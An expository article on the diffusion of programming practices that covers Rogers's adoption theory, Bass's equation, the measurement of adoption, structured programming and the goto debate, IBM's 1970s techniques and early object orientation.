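# How new programming practices spread among developers, and why some did not

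## What it means for a practice to spread, and how spread is measured

A programming practice is a repeated way of working that a programmer must learn and keep up, such as writing an automatic test for each new piece of code. Since the 1960s, researchers, consultants and companies have offered programmers many new practices. Some became so ordinary that newcomers learn them without hearing that they were ever new, such as structured programming, which builds programs from sequence, choice and repetition instead of free jumps between lines. Others reached few working programmers despite eminent advocates and years of university teaching, such as formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Social scientists call the spread of a new practice through a population over time its diffusion, and they studied it among farmers, doctors and schoolteachers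 for decades before anyone applied their ideas to software. AI systems now write code too, and they may come to devise practices that people would then have to learn or ignore.

### Practices and tools

A programmer can install a tool but not a practice, and most software innovations combine the two. Version control, for example, means recording successive states of source code so that programmers can trace, undo and merge changes. Installing the program that does the recording takes a few minutes. Programmers also need to develop the habits of saving changes in small, coherent steps, describing each step in words a colleague can follow, and merging often enough to keep their versions from diverging. A team that installs the program but saves everything only once a month has adopted very little of the practice.

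Test-driven development (TDD) is almost entirely a habit rather than a product. The programmer writes a failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code, and starts again. This requires only a program that runs tests and reports failures. Programmers who write their tests after the code use the same program, so what is new in TDD is the order of the work.

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the standard work in the field, distinguishes the physical tool in a technology from the information behind it. Some innovations, such as assembly-line production and management by objectives, consist almost entirely of information, and Rogers warned that researchers have trouble tracing their adoption because there is no object to look for. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, made the point for programmers with a cooking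 comparison: a technique can improve a sauce, but the pot and the spoon do not. Vendors keep sales records of their tools, but habits leave much less evidence, which causes much of the confusion about which practices have succeeded.

### The S-shaped curve and the adopter categories

Rogers describes diffusion as the communication of an innovation through various channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The innovation need only seem new to the person who encounters it, so a technique from 1970 can be an innovation in a company that discovers it today. That person first learns of it, then forms an opinion, decides for or against it, puts it to use and finally looks for confirmation that the decision was right. Adoption is the decision to start using the practice in full, which most people make only after a small trial. The decision does not show that regular use followed.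 Journals and other mass media are good at making people aware of an innovation, but in the later steps most people rely on the experience of others like themselves and pay little attention to scientific evaluations.

This reliance on peers produces the S-shaped curve for which the theory is best known. At first there are few adopters to hear from, and growth is slow. Each new adopter adds a source of advice, so growth speeds up, and it slows again when few people remain to persuade. Rogers placed the take-off at somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent adoption. The marketing scholar Frank Bass put much the same idea into an equation in 1969, which Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, set out as follows:

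dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the fraction of potential adopters who have adopted by time t, and 1 − F is the fraction who have not. The number p stands for influence from outside, such as advertising, and q for the influence of people who have already adopted. Growth is fastest when F equals 1/2 − p/(2q). For the eleven consumer durables that Bass analysed, q was between 9 and 86 times as large as p, which puts the fastest growth at 44 to 49 per cent adoption.

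Those products included refrigerators and television sets, and the equation suits them better than it suits a practice, because it has no term for people who stop using what they adopted. Rogers cites a study of Wisconsin farmers in which, in any given year, about as many people dropped an innovation as took it up for the first time. The equation also assumes that F eventually rises to 100 per cent of the potential adopters, so somebody has to decide beforehand who they are.

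Rogers divided adopters into five categories by cutting a bell-shaped curve of adoption times at the mean and at whole standard deviations from it.

| Category | Share of adopters | Time of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the mean |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | between two and one standard deviations before |
| Early majority | 34% | from one standard deviation before up to the mean |
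| Late majority | 34% | from the mean to one standard deviation after |
| Laggards | 16% | more than one standard deviation after |

The percentages, such as 2.5 per cent for innovators, come from the geometry of the normal curve rather than from counts of programmers, although presentations to software managers can easily give the opposite impression. Mahajan and colleagues object that Rogers gives no empirical or analytical reason why the groups should be the same size for every product, and they doubt that adoption times usually follow a normal curve. Rogers called the categories ideal types, with no sharp breaks between them, and conceded that they leave out people who never adopt. This omission is serious for software, because if a practice stalls at a fifth of programmers, the categories leave out the other four-fifths.

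### What makes adoption faster or slower

Rogers explained why some innovations spread faster than others by five attributes, as perceived by potential adopters. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. A programmer who has just lost a day's work to an overwritten file needs little persuading to use version control. Compatibility is how well the innovation fits adopters' existing values, experience and needs. Agile methods, which run projects in short cycles with frequent delivery and feedback, fit badly in a firm whose contracts fix every feature a year ahead. Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use, and it slows adoption, while the other four attributes speed it up. Formal verification is hard for many programmers because it requires them to write specifications in a mathematical notation they have never studied.

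Trialability is the chance to experiment on a small scale. A programmer can write one unit test, a small program that automatically checks one part of another program, and delete it the next day if it proves useless. It is harder for a company to try a new design method on a tenth of a product. Every farmer in the Iowa study of hybrid seed corn, which Rogers used as his classic example, planted some of the new seed before switching completely. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. It is low for TDD, because finished code can look the same whether its tests were written first or last.

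Rogers reports that Tornatzky and Klein, who reviewed 75 studies in 1981, found more support for three of the five attributes (relative advantage, compatibility and complexity) than for the other two. His remarks on preventive innovations may be more useful for programming than either of the less supported attributes. Seat belts and insurance guard against an event that might never have happened anyway, so the motive to adopt them is weak, and they spread slowly even among people who approve of them. Tests and proofs have the same disadvantage, because their benefit is a fault that does not occur.

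Because the attributes are perceptions, an innovation can have them without being good. *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, an article on diffusion research, criticises the field for assuming that innovations benefit the people who adopt them, which makes it hard to ask when inefficient techniques spread or efficient ones are rejected. Adoption figures, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of an innovation's merit.

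### How long software technologies have taken

The best-known attempt to put dates on this process for software is Redwine and Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985). They traced seventeen technologies, most of which began in the 1960s and 1970s. These included structured programming, abstract data types, compiler construction, formal verification, knowledge-based systems, software metrics, cost models, the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 programming system and several military standards.

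In Redwine and Riddle's scheme, each technology passes through six phases. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes the boundaries between them in detail. Basic research lasts until somebody states the central idea or the problem clearly. During concept formulation, people discuss the idea informally and develop partial solutions, until a paper or demonstration presents a clear solution. During development and extension, people make the first trial uses and generalise the approach until a usable version exists. In the internal enhancement and exploration phase, the developers improve the technology and apply it to real problems, and in the external phase outsiders do the same. Popularisation begins once the technology is of production quality and has sellers or many users. Redwine and Riddle set two milestones in this phase, at 40 and 70 per cent of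 the community.

Software ideas took 17 years on average to go from concept to readiness for popularisation, with a range of 11 to 23. That period ends roughly where mass diffusion starts, though people sometimes quote the 17 years as the time an idea needs to reach common use. The starting point is also a little uncertain, because Pfleeger counts the 23-year case from concept formulation, while Locklear counts it from basic research.

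A larger weakness, which Pfleeger pointed out, is that Redwine and Riddle defined "technology" loosely. Their list includes Unix, which a computer centre installs, structured programming, which is a way of thinking, and Air Force Regulation 800-14, which contractors had to obey. An average over such different things has no obvious meaning for any other technology. Only six of the technologies had reached the last phase by 1985, and a sample of completed cases tends to favour the quick ones. Redwine and Riddle wrote that they had too few cases to establish a normal course, and that the timeline of one technology would hardly predict that of another. The study supports the modest conclusion that a decade or more between an idea and its wide availability was common in that period.

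Pfleeger raised another difficulty with the 40 and 70 per cent figures. A technique for building compilers is of no use to somebody who designs web pages, so she preferred to count spread only among the people for whom a technology is suitable, though she admitted that they are often hard to identify. The choice of group can change whether a practice counts as a success. Formal verification looks like a failure among all programmers, but it might look quite different among those who write software for aircraft.

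### Buying, trying and using

Even with the right audience, the number of adopters depends on how adoption is defined. Suppose 100 firms buy a new design tool, 60 of them try it on a project, and 15 come to use it regularly. The vendor can truthfully report 100 customers, but a visitor would find only 15 firms using the tool regularly. The assimilation gap is the difference between the number of organisations that have acquired an innovation and the number that use it regularly, which here is 85 firms.

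The term comes from *The illusory diffusion of innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999), which compared cumulative curves of the two counts over time, because a gap in a single year may only be a delay. If 80 of the 100 firms use the tool regularly three years later, the early buyers were just slow, but if the figure is still 15, the sales curve was misleading from the start. Someone who sees only purchases may expect the technology to become universal and commit a company to it after other buyers have already put it aside. Fichman and Kemerer found such gaps in data on three software technologies. The widest was for CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which are programs for drawing designs and generating code from them.

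They named two conditions that make a wide gap likely. One is increasing returns to adoption, where an innovation becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which gives firms a reason to adopt early. The other is a knowledge barrier, the learning an organisation must do before it can use an innovation. A firm can buy the innovation long before it has learned how to use it.

Even a count of the firms that use a tool regularly doesn't show how widely each firm uses it. Swanson's *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* lists the many definitions of assimilation that researchers have used, including the share of a firm's development projects that use a tool. If the 15 firms in the example that use the tool regularly do so on one project in three, and all 100 firms that paid for it run the same number of projects, the tool is used on 5 per cent of those 100 firms' projects.

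### Surveys, repositories and editors

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what programmers do, and the oldest is to ask them. *Adoption of Software Engineering Innovations in Organizations* (Bayer and Melone, 1989) reports a careful survey of this kind. In the spring of 1988, interviewers telephoned about 75 American defence contractors and completed 296 interviews on five innovations, including structured programming and the programming language Ada. They asked separately about developing the capability to use an innovation, trying it on a test project and using it in production, so that a firm that had only trained some staff would not count as a user. But for each technology, a single informant in each business unit supplied the dates and answered for every programmer there.

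Survey results also depend on how respondents interpret a word. Rogers criticizes his own 1954 interview with an Iowa farmer about using a weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he applied it, but Rogers just ticked "adopter".

Evidence from code repositories does not depend on memory. A repository is where a version-control system keeps a project's history, including the author and time of every saved change, and researchers can search thousands of them for test files, language features or patterns of merging. However, repositories do not record what happened between saved changes. If a programmer saves a test and the code it checks together, researchers cannot tell from the record which was written first. Tests may also sit in a project for years without anyone running them. Researchers mostly have access to public repositories, so the private code of banks, hospitals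 and arms manufacturers is largely missing.

Software inside a code editor can record each edit and test run as it happens, preserving their order. Researchers have used such recordings to check programmers' own accounts of their testing. The people recorded are volunteers, who may not resemble their colleagues and may work differently because they know they are being recorded. The recordings also miss whatever happens away from the editor, such as a design discussion at a whiteboard or ten minutes of thought.

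When a practice is mostly habit, a survey figure alone deserves little confidence. Suppose a programmer writes the code first, adds tests an hour later, commits both together and sincerely believes that this is test-driven development (TDD). A survey would count this programmer as a TDD user. The repository wouldn't show whether the code or the tests came first, and only a recording of the editor would reveal the order.

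### Rejected, unused, diluted or absorbed

When people call a practice a failure, they may mean any of four things. The simplest is rejection. Rogers distinguished active rejection, in which someone considers an innovation and perhaps tries it before declining, from passive rejection, in which they never seriously consider it. People can also reject a practice after adopting it, because they found something better or because it disappointed them. These cases call for different remedies. More publicity might help a practice that programmers have never considered, but it would do little for one they tried and disliked.

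Organisations may also buy a tool and not use it. In *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, Kemerer (1992) asked why some organisations bought integrated CASE tools but left them unused, and suggested that managers had misunderstood how learning affects productivity. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 firms bought the tool but never tried it, so they did not reject it in the ordinary sense.

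Dilution is harder to see, because people keep the name of a practice and some of its parts but drop or alter the rest. Rogers called such changes re-invention. He cited a national survey of American schools in which 56 per cent of adopters used only selected parts of an educational innovation, and 20 per cent of the adoptions involved large changes. He did not think this was necessarily bad. Schools that had reshaped an innovation were less likely to abandon it later, probably because it suited them better. Whether a diluted practice still works depends on whether its parts can work without one another. A team that holds the short daily meetings of agile methods but delivers software once a year has kept the part that takes the least effort and lost the frequent feedback the methods are meant to provide.

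In the last outcome, a practice becomes so widespread that people stop mentioning it, which can produce the same figures as failure. Swanson describes how an innovation that an organisation has fully assimilated becomes part of the ordinary work, and people use its ideas without noticing them. A language or platform can speed this up by making the practice the default, so that programmers follow it unless they act to avoid it. Few programmers today would say they do structured programming, although they write loops and conditions all day. Counts of the name in job advertisements or conference programmes will therefore show a decline, even though the practice appears in almost every file of code.

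## Structured programming

A computer carries out a program's instructions in order unless one of them sends it elsewhere. In most programming languages of the 1960s, the usual instruction for this was "go to", followed by a label that could mark almost any place in the program. Structured programming removed most of that freedom by limiting programs to sequence, choice and repetition.

### One search, with and without jumps

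Suppose a program has to look for a name in a list of n names and print its position. A programmer of the 1960s might have written it with jumps:

```
         set i to 1
again:   if i > n, go to missing
         if name[i] is the wanted name, go to found
         add 1 to i
         go to again
found:   print i
         go to done
missing: print "not in the list"
done:
```

A while loop repeats the indented line for as long as its condition holds. With one, the search becomes:

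```
set i to 1
while i <= n and name[i] is not the wanted name
    add 1 to i
if i <= n
    print i
else
    print "not in the list"
```

Both versions compare the same names in the same order, but the second is easier to check because its loop has one way in and one way out. Each time the computer reaches the while line, none of the first i − 1 names is the wanted one. When the loop stops, either i has passed the end of the list or name[i] is the wanted name. Mathematical proofs about programs start from facts like these. Both facts hold for the first version too, but only if no instruction elsewhere jumps to "again" with a different value of i. A reader can see that none does in a nine-line program, but would have to search a program of several thousand lines for every jump to that label.

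Böhm and Jacopini (1966), in *Flow Diagrams, Turing Machines, and Languages with only Two Formation Rules*, proved that every program with jumps has an equivalent that uses only sequence, selection and repetition. They also gave a procedure for the conversion, though the converted program may need extra variables.

One simple way to remove "go to" from a program is to number its pieces and run them from a single loop. Each piece ends by storing the number of the next piece in a variable, and the loop then runs that piece. The reader now has to follow the changing number, which is no easier than following the jumps. The theorem therefore showed that programmers could do without "go to", but not that they would be better off.

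### Dijkstra's letter and Knuth's reply

In March 1968, the *Communications of the ACM* printed a two-page letter by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, *A Case against the GO TO Statement*. Dijkstra argued that people are good at grasping fixed relations but poor at picturing a process that unfolds in time. Programmers write and read a program as text, yet the process the computer carries out is what has to be right, so he concluded that the text should correspond to the process as simply as possible.

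To make this precise, Dijkstra imagined stopping the computer at an arbitrary moment and asked what someone would have to write down to bring a second run to the same point. If the program contains only instructions in sequence and choices between them, one place in the text is enough. Procedures, which are named pieces of code that other pieces call, require a list of places, one for each call still in progress. A loop also requires a count of repetitions. In the search above, "at the line that adds 1, for the third time" identifies the point completely. Dijkstra called these places and counts coordinates, and he stressed that the programmer does not choose them, because they follow from the text and the run.

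Readers need these coordinates because a variable's value is meaningful only in relation to how far the process has got. Dijkstra's example was a variable n that counts the people in a room. After somebody enters and before the program adds 1, n is one too low. A reader of a structured program can point to the places where this happens. With unrestricted jumps, the only coordinate that always identifies a unique point in the process is the number of actions since the program started, and nobody could use that number to say when n is one too low.

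Dijkstra wanted to abolish "go to" from all but the lowest-level languages. He would have accepted constructions beyond those he had listed, such as a way to abandon a computation early, if they preserved the coordinates for describing a program's progress. He also advised against converting programs mechanically with Böhm and Jacopini's procedure, because the result was unlikely to be clearer. Many people missed these qualifications. The journal chose the title "Go To Statement Considered Harmful", and the blog Wordyard (2006) quotes Dijkstra's later complaint that authors often cited the letter after reading only the title.

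Dijkstra offered little evidence that "go to" was harmful. He wrote that he had observed for years that programmers who used it more densely were worse, but he gave no data, and "go to" may not have been the cause, since weak programmers may simply have used it more.

Donald Knuth of Stanford University made the best-known case against a ban in *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974). He and his colleague Robert Floyd had already used a table search as one of two test cases in *Notes on Avoiding "GO TO" Statements* (1970). The search above shows one difficulty. When the while loop stops, the program has to test i again to determine why it stopped. The version with jumps goes straight to "found" or "missing" without a second test. The extra test takes little time here, but it may matter in code that runs millions of times.

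*An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories* (Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues, 2015) summarises which uses of goto Knuth considered acceptable. He accepted jumps that replace recursion (a procedure calling itself), remove true-or-false variables, or pass control back and forth between two routines. He did not want programmers to use jumps to build loops or to leave a computation after an error. He thought the debate should focus on the structure of programs, and he complained that some languages had only renamed the jump. Dijkstra agreed with him at least in part, and worried, in a remark that Knuth quoted, that others were "making a religion out of it".

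Knuth also had to learn the new style. MathWorks (2009) quotes him recalling his frustration when he could not see how to write certain programs without jumps. He would run to Floyd's office, and Floyd usually showed him how. Knuth was already among the most accomplished programmers in the world, and most others did not have a colleague like Floyd nearby to help them.

### IBM's package

A manager who accepted Dijkstra's argument still needed courses, manuals and standards. IBM, the dominant computer manufacturer of the time, supplied all three. Its customer booklet *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) covers six techniques. IBM's Federal Systems Division had often used four of them together: structured programming, top-down development, chief programmer teams and support libraries. IBM reported clear gains in productivity and quality on projects that used all four, but it gave no figures,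 and because the techniques were used together, it is impossible to tell from these projects what each one contributed.

Structured coding combined the three arrangements (sequence, choice and loop) with layout rules. Programmers indented each loop and choice to make the logic visible, and kept each unit of code to about fifty lines, or one printed page. IBM justified the method by Böhm and Jacopini's theorem and compared it to building complex circuits from AND, OR and NOT gates. The comparison fit what the theorem proves, but IBM's main promise was that the code would be easier to read and maintain, which the theorem does not address.

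Top-down development changed the order of work. Programmers had usually written the lowest-level units first, tested each with a throwaway driver program, and combined them at the end, when they often discovered that the units did not fit together. IBM advised them to write the top-level unit first and put a stub in place of each missing unit. A stub is a dummy that might only print a message to show that the program has reached it. The team could then test the program from the start, replacing the stubs one at a time.

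In HIPO (Hierarchy plus Input-Process-Output), a designer drew a chart of the system's functions, from general to detailed, and then a three-part diagram of the inputs, steps and outputs of each function. In a structured walk-through, the author of a design or piece of code took four to six colleagues through it step by step. They received the material several days beforehand, met for two hours at most, and listed errors without trying to correct them. Managers normally stayed away, because IBM expected authors to become defensive if they thought the list of errors would count against them.

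The last two techniques gave people new jobs. A chief programmer designed the program, wrote its most critical parts and reviewed everyone else's code. A senior backup programmer could take over if needed. A few more programmers worked under them, along with a full-time librarian who ran the development support library. Programmers marked their changes on paper. The librarian arranged the computer runs, collected all the output, "good or bad", and filed it in binders that the whole project could read. IBM aimed to turn programming from a "private art" into a "public practice".

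### What the customers kept

IBM's three training institutes in the United States gave about 40 seminars a year on these techniques, so many companies at least knew of them. *Using Some New Programming Techniques* (1977), from the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, found that companies followed the advice very unevenly. It drew on interviews, published accounts and a survey by John Holton of 23 larger companies in the Los Angeles area.

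| Technique | Use by 1977 |
|---|---|
| Structured coding | 14 of Holton's 23 companies used some form of structured programming |
| Top-down development | 14 of 23 |
| Structured walk-throughs | 14 of 23 |
| HIPO charts | Mixed; some companies tried them and moved the same information to another format |
| Chief programmer teams | Many variants, mostly without a librarian |
| Development support library | 12 of 23 used library software, but none had the full library or a librarian on a project team |

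The users of structured programming in Holton's survey thought it probably made programs more expensive to run but easier to debug and maintain. On one measured project, structured code took 6 to 10 per cent more memory. However, using "some form" of structured programming often meant using only part of it. The definition given by F. Terry Baker, who had introduced the techniques in a production setting, also required team members to read each other's code and managers to approve every exception to the rules. EDP Analyzer heard of no project manager who reviewed the team's code.

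Walk-throughs made up for some of this. They were the most highly praised technique, although companies moved them earlier in the work. People told the newsletter that they might need three walk-throughs during design and one during coding. One group at Hughes Aircraft stopped requiring them for code because its reviewers had already gone through the designs so thoroughly. Companies also adjusted top-down development. Hughes and the defence contractor TRW worked from the top and the bottom at the same time, and Hughes wrote its most complex low-level units first. Holton's companies nevertheless reported a bigger benefit from top-down development than from structured programming.

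TRW's business data-processing group gave up HIPO because its charts were large, cumbersome and of little help in talking to users. The group kept diagrams of how the units fitted together and added pseudocode, an informal outline of the program in structured English. Interviewees recommended pseudocode more warmly than almost anything else, partly because a design written in it was easy to turn into code.

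TRW also rejected chief programmer teams, which its study group considered the weakest idea in the package. Mellon Bank in Pittsburgh, however, ranked them among its three best-performing practices, along with walk-throughs and interactive debugging. The bank had organised its projects in much the same way before IBM's campaign, so it had little to change. In Rogers's terms, the teams were compatible with the bank's existing practice, so its approval is weak evidence that other companies could have adopted them. Even Mellon left out the librarian. At other companies, the chief was often a chief designer, who might write little or no code.

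The library had a few devoted users. Columbus Mutual Life, an insurance company in Ohio, had up to 30 programmers on one large project and three people, a former clerk and two former keypunch operators, who worked as secretaries and librarians. The data processing manager said that the company would not work any other way. But the three had spent much of their time carrying decks of punched cards to the computer room and bringing printouts back, until the company bought software for submitting jobs remotely. From 1976, programmers at TRW could type in their own changes. As terminals spread, librarians had less to do, and companies that were satisfied with their existing arrangements saw no reason to hire one. The job died out, but its central idea, a shared record of every version of the code, survived in version control.

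### Two attempts at the same company

Enthusiasm and formal courses were not enough to make the techniques work. McDonnell-Douglas Automation, the computing arm of the aircraft manufacturer, first tried to introduce five at once: structured programming, chief programmer teams, an online library, top-down programming and walk-throughs. Three chief programmers spent five months writing standards. Twenty programmers then took a two-week course on structured programming and chief programmer teams, and spent another week learning the interactive terminal system. They applied everything to one small new project and four modifications of existing programs. Charles Holmes, who described the attempt, blamed its failure on excessive ambition, a lack of coaching, and not being able to see what other companies had experienced.

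On the second attempt, the company taught structured programming, top-down programming, pseudocode and walk-throughs in one two-week course. Several months later, after the staff had used these techniques at work, it added courses on the teams and the library. It left terminal training until later still. Projects then finished faster, and the staff believed that quality had improved. Introducing the techniques in stages probably helped, but the second attempt also benefited from the mistakes of the first. The first projects had also been a poor choice. Many people told EDP Analyzer that using the techniques on an old program usually meant starting over.

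Other companies most often succeeded with a pilot project. A manager and one or more senior programmers took a course, tried the techniques on real work, wrote standards for the department and only then trained more people. When a company trained only its junior programmers, the techniques were unlikely to spread.

### The defence contractors

A decade later, the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with funding from the US Department of Defense, collected figures on this process. In the 1988 survey by Bayer and Melone, 68 business units answered questions about structured programming. Of these, 85 per cent had trained or hired people for it and 81 per cent had used it in production. Production use began in mid-1980 on average, twelve years after Dijkstra's letter, with dates ranging from 1970 to 1988. The survey included only units that had at least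 considered structured programming, so the share of all contractors using it was below 81 per cent.

Only 43 per cent had run a trial project first. Unlike Rogers's Iowa farmers, many of these contractors went straight to full use. Bayer and Melone suggest that the risk was low, since structured programming required no capital spending and was well known by then. Most of the resources that went into adoption were used for learning. On average, training prepared by the unit's own staff took 42.5 per cent, written material 22.8 per cent, outside training 9 per cent and visits to other organisations 2.9 per cent.

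Units that made heavy use of in-house training tended to reach production earlier, while those that made heavy use of outside trainers tended to reach it later and with more difficulty. This may be because colleagues teach better than consultants, but a unit with few people who knew the method would have needed outsiders more, and would have had a harder time whoever taught it.

Survey respondents also named the main advocate of each innovation. Broad support among technical managers and staff had the most consistently favourable record across all five technologies. For structured programming, it was associated with earlier and smoother adoption at every stage. Advocacy by top management, which much of the earlier literature had recommended, was significantly associated only with the trial stage, where the results were mixed. Where technical staff were the main advocates, organisations were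 generally more likely to complete the stages of adoption but usually found the process less smooth.

These are correlations from a single round of interviews, and Bayer and Melone warn against firm causal conclusions. Broad support may help a practice spread, but a practice that suits an organisation will also attract broad support. They also tested many associations on only a few dozen units per technology, so some of the significant ones are probably due to chance, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

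### The jumps that remained

Structured programming did not eliminate "go to". Nagappan and colleagues examined more than two million C files from 11,627 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found "go to" in 11.47 per cent of the files and in just over a quarter of the projects. To learn what programmers used it for, they read one function (C's term for a procedure) from each of 384 randomly chosen files that contained it.

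| Purpose or pattern | Share of sampled functions |
|---|---|
| Handling errors | 80% |
| Cleaning up before the function ends | 40% |
| Leaving a loop | 10% |
| Building a loop | 9% |
| Tangled jumps ("spaghetti") | 6% |

About 90 per cent of the functions contained jumps forward in the text, and only 14 per cent contained jumps backward, which are harder to follow. These categories overlap, and each figure has a margin of about five percentage points. Typically, a function takes several steps in turn, such as reserving memory and opening a file. If one fails, the function jumps to a few lines at its end that report the error and release whatever it has already obtained.

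The team then looked for signs of harm in six large C projects by checking the bug fixes made in the 180 days after a release. In four projects, no fix removed or altered a "go to". In the other two, a small number did, but the team read those fixes and found that the jump had not caused any of the bugs. This is only partly reassuring, because developers may have caught the worst cases before release, and a jump can confuse a programmer into making a mistake that is later fixed without changing the jump.

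Nagappan and colleagues do not credit Dijkstra with this restraint, because they had no comparable sample from before 1968 and did not ask the programmers for their reasons. Their sample was also heavily skewed towards operating systems and networking, which made up about 85 per cent of the files. The most common use of goto was to handle errors, which Knuth had wanted to avoid. C programmers use it this way largely because C has no special construction for errors, whereas Java, for example, has one for catching them and another for cleaning up afterwards.

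### From discipline to default

In *A Case Against the GOTO*, Wulf argued that the good uses of "go to" fall into a small number of cases, and that a language could provide a specific construct for each. He had helped to design such a language, Bliss, which had no "go to". Unexpectedly, leaving it out also made it easier for the compiler, which translates code for the machine, to work out the possible paths through a program and produce faster code.

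The basic constructions of structured programming existed before the controversy over it. In lecture slides on the history of programming languages, Xavier Leroy contrasts Fortran IV of 1961, in which a comparison led to a jump to a numbered line, with Algol of 1960, which already had if-then-else and while. But Algol had few users in business, where most people wrote COBOL, or among scientists in the United States, who mostly wrote Fortran. At first, these programmers had to practice structured programming as a discipline, imitating the missing constructions with carefully placed jumps, or else use an add-on such as IBM's SCOBOL, which supported structured programming in COBOL. The 1977 Fortran standard added if-then-else, which made it easy to write choices in a structured way.

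*Harmful GOTOs, Premature Optimizations, and Programming Myths are the Root of all Evil* (Videla, 2015) opens with Knuth's question of whether to ban "go to" or educate people against it. Both have happened. C kept "go to", and teachers warn students about it. Java's designers reserved the word so that nobody could use it, and provided a way to leave several nested loops at once. Python has no "go to" either, and it made indentation, which in 1974 was only one of IBM's recommended habits, part of the grammar, so a program with the wrong indentation may not run.

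A default like this removes most of the effort of learning. The software engineer Barry Boehm, whom EDP Analyzer cites, thought that programmers needed substantial education, practice and encouragement to unlearn their old habits. Someone whose first language is Python has no such habits to unlearn, and can write a while loop without a two-week course or help from someone like Bob Floyd. But the default covers only part of what IBM taught. A Python programmer can't jump to an arbitrary line, but can still write a two-thousand-line function that no colleague reads.

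## Object orientation

Structured programming organised a program's steps but did not limit which procedures could read or change a given piece of data. Object orientation organises a program as objects that hold data together with the operations on it.

### One order of theatre tickets

Suppose a program has to add up the tickets in a customer's order, and students pay half price. A programmer trained in procedures might write:

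```
procedure price(ticket)
    if ticket.kind is "student"
        return ticket.base / 2
    else
        return ticket.base
```

In an object-oriented language, the same rule and the loop that uses it could look like this:

```
class Ticket
    data: base
    method price()
        return base

class StudentTicket inherits from Ticket
    method price()
        return base / 2

total = 0
for each t in order
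    total = total + t.price()
```

A class is a description from which a program can make any number of objects. Each ticket object has its own base price, but objects of the same class share its methods, which are procedures that belong to the class. StudentTicket inherits everything from Ticket but replaces the method for the price. The expression t.price() sends the message "price" to the object t, and the class of t determines which of the two methods runs.

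If the theatre introduces a ticket for pensioners, the object-oriented programmer writes a new class and leaves the loop alone. The procedural programmer has to find every procedure that tests the kind of ticket, which may include others such as one for printing. New operations are easier to add to the procedural version. Adding refunds takes one new procedure there, but the object-oriented version may need a new method in every class with its own refund rule.

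Programmers moving to object orientation still used loops and conditionals inside methods, but they had to unlearn the habit of starting from a main sequence of steps and dividing it into smaller ones. In an object-oriented program, control passes from object to object, and no single page shows the whole sequence. Inheritance makes the sequence harder to follow, because a reader may find a method in the parent class, see that it calls another method, and have to go back down to the subclass that overrides the second one. *A Review of Experimental Investigations into Object-Oriented Technology* (Deligiannis, Shepperd and colleagues, 2002) lists this "yo-yo problem" among the known drawbacks.

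It is less clear that old habits did lasting harm. In one experiment in their review, Agarwal and colleagues gave six hours of object-oriented training to 22 experienced systems analysts and 24 business students with little background in procedural methods. Both groups then modelled two business systems. The analysts did significantly better than the students on the system suited to an object-oriented approach, where a "procedural mindset" should have hurt them most. But the analysts may have understood business systems better, which could have hidden some harm from their old habits.

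### From Simula to Java

Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard introduced classes and inheritance in Simula 67, a language they designed in Oslo for simulation. Ships in a simulated harbour and customers in a simulated bank are easy to think of as objects. In the 1970s, Alan Kay's group at Xerox in California built Smalltalk, in which numbers are objects too and nearly everything happens through messages. Smalltalk had its own graphical environment, so programmers who switched to it gave up their familiar editor and all their existing code.

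Bjarne Stroustrup of Bell Labs created C++ by adding Simula's classes to C, which many programmers already knew. The first commercial version appeared in 1985. Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995. Its syntax resembles that of C++, but every method has to belong to a class.

By then, consultants had been recommending objects to managers for years. In *Object Orientation*, Pawson (1991) presented them to the corporate members of the Butler Cox Foundation in London as a response to the failure of traditional development. The market-research firm INPUT warned in a report that vendors' claims went far beyond what managers and programmers had experienced.

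### The 1993 forecast

Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer gave managers a way to judge such claims in *Adoption of Software Engineering Process Innovations* (1993), which rated a new technology on two scales. Organisational adoptability is how easily one organisation can take up the technology, judged by Rogers's five attributes. Community adoptability concerns increasing returns to adoption, such as the extra tools, textbooks and trained recruits that a popular programming language has.

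Four things determine the second rating. Prior technology drag is the advantage an older technology has because so many people already use it. Irreversibility is the extent to which adopters sink money and training into the new technology that they could not recover. Sponsorship means that some organisation sets standards and promotes the technology, and expectations are people's beliefs about how widely others will adopt it. Low, Cavaye and Cater-Steel, in *System Development in the New Millennium*, set out the four resulting predictions:

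| | Low community adoptability | High community adoptability |
|---|---|---|
| **High organisational adoptability** | Niche: a fast start, then a plateau short of dominance | Dominant technology: rapid adoption |
| **Low organisational adoptability** | Experimental: the technology must evolve before mainstream organisations adopt it | Slow mover: steady but slow spread |

Fichman and Kemerer classed object orientation as experimental and predicted that large in-house business departments would not adopt it quickly. These departments typically had a lot of COBOL to maintain and would have had to retrain their staff without an agreed standard for object-oriented design. In a note to *Adoption of Software Engineering Process Innovations*, they acknowledged that object orientation might deserve a different rating for operating systems, computer-aided design and simulation, because objects suit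 them better. They also cited research suggesting that disappointed early adopters can turn others against a technology, and that these opinions persist even after the technology improves.

In 1994, Dick and Rouse applied the same grid to four organisations in Sydney and Melbourne and put object orientation in the niche category. Australian conditions may have differed, but the disagreement also suggests that the ratings depend heavily on whom researchers ask.

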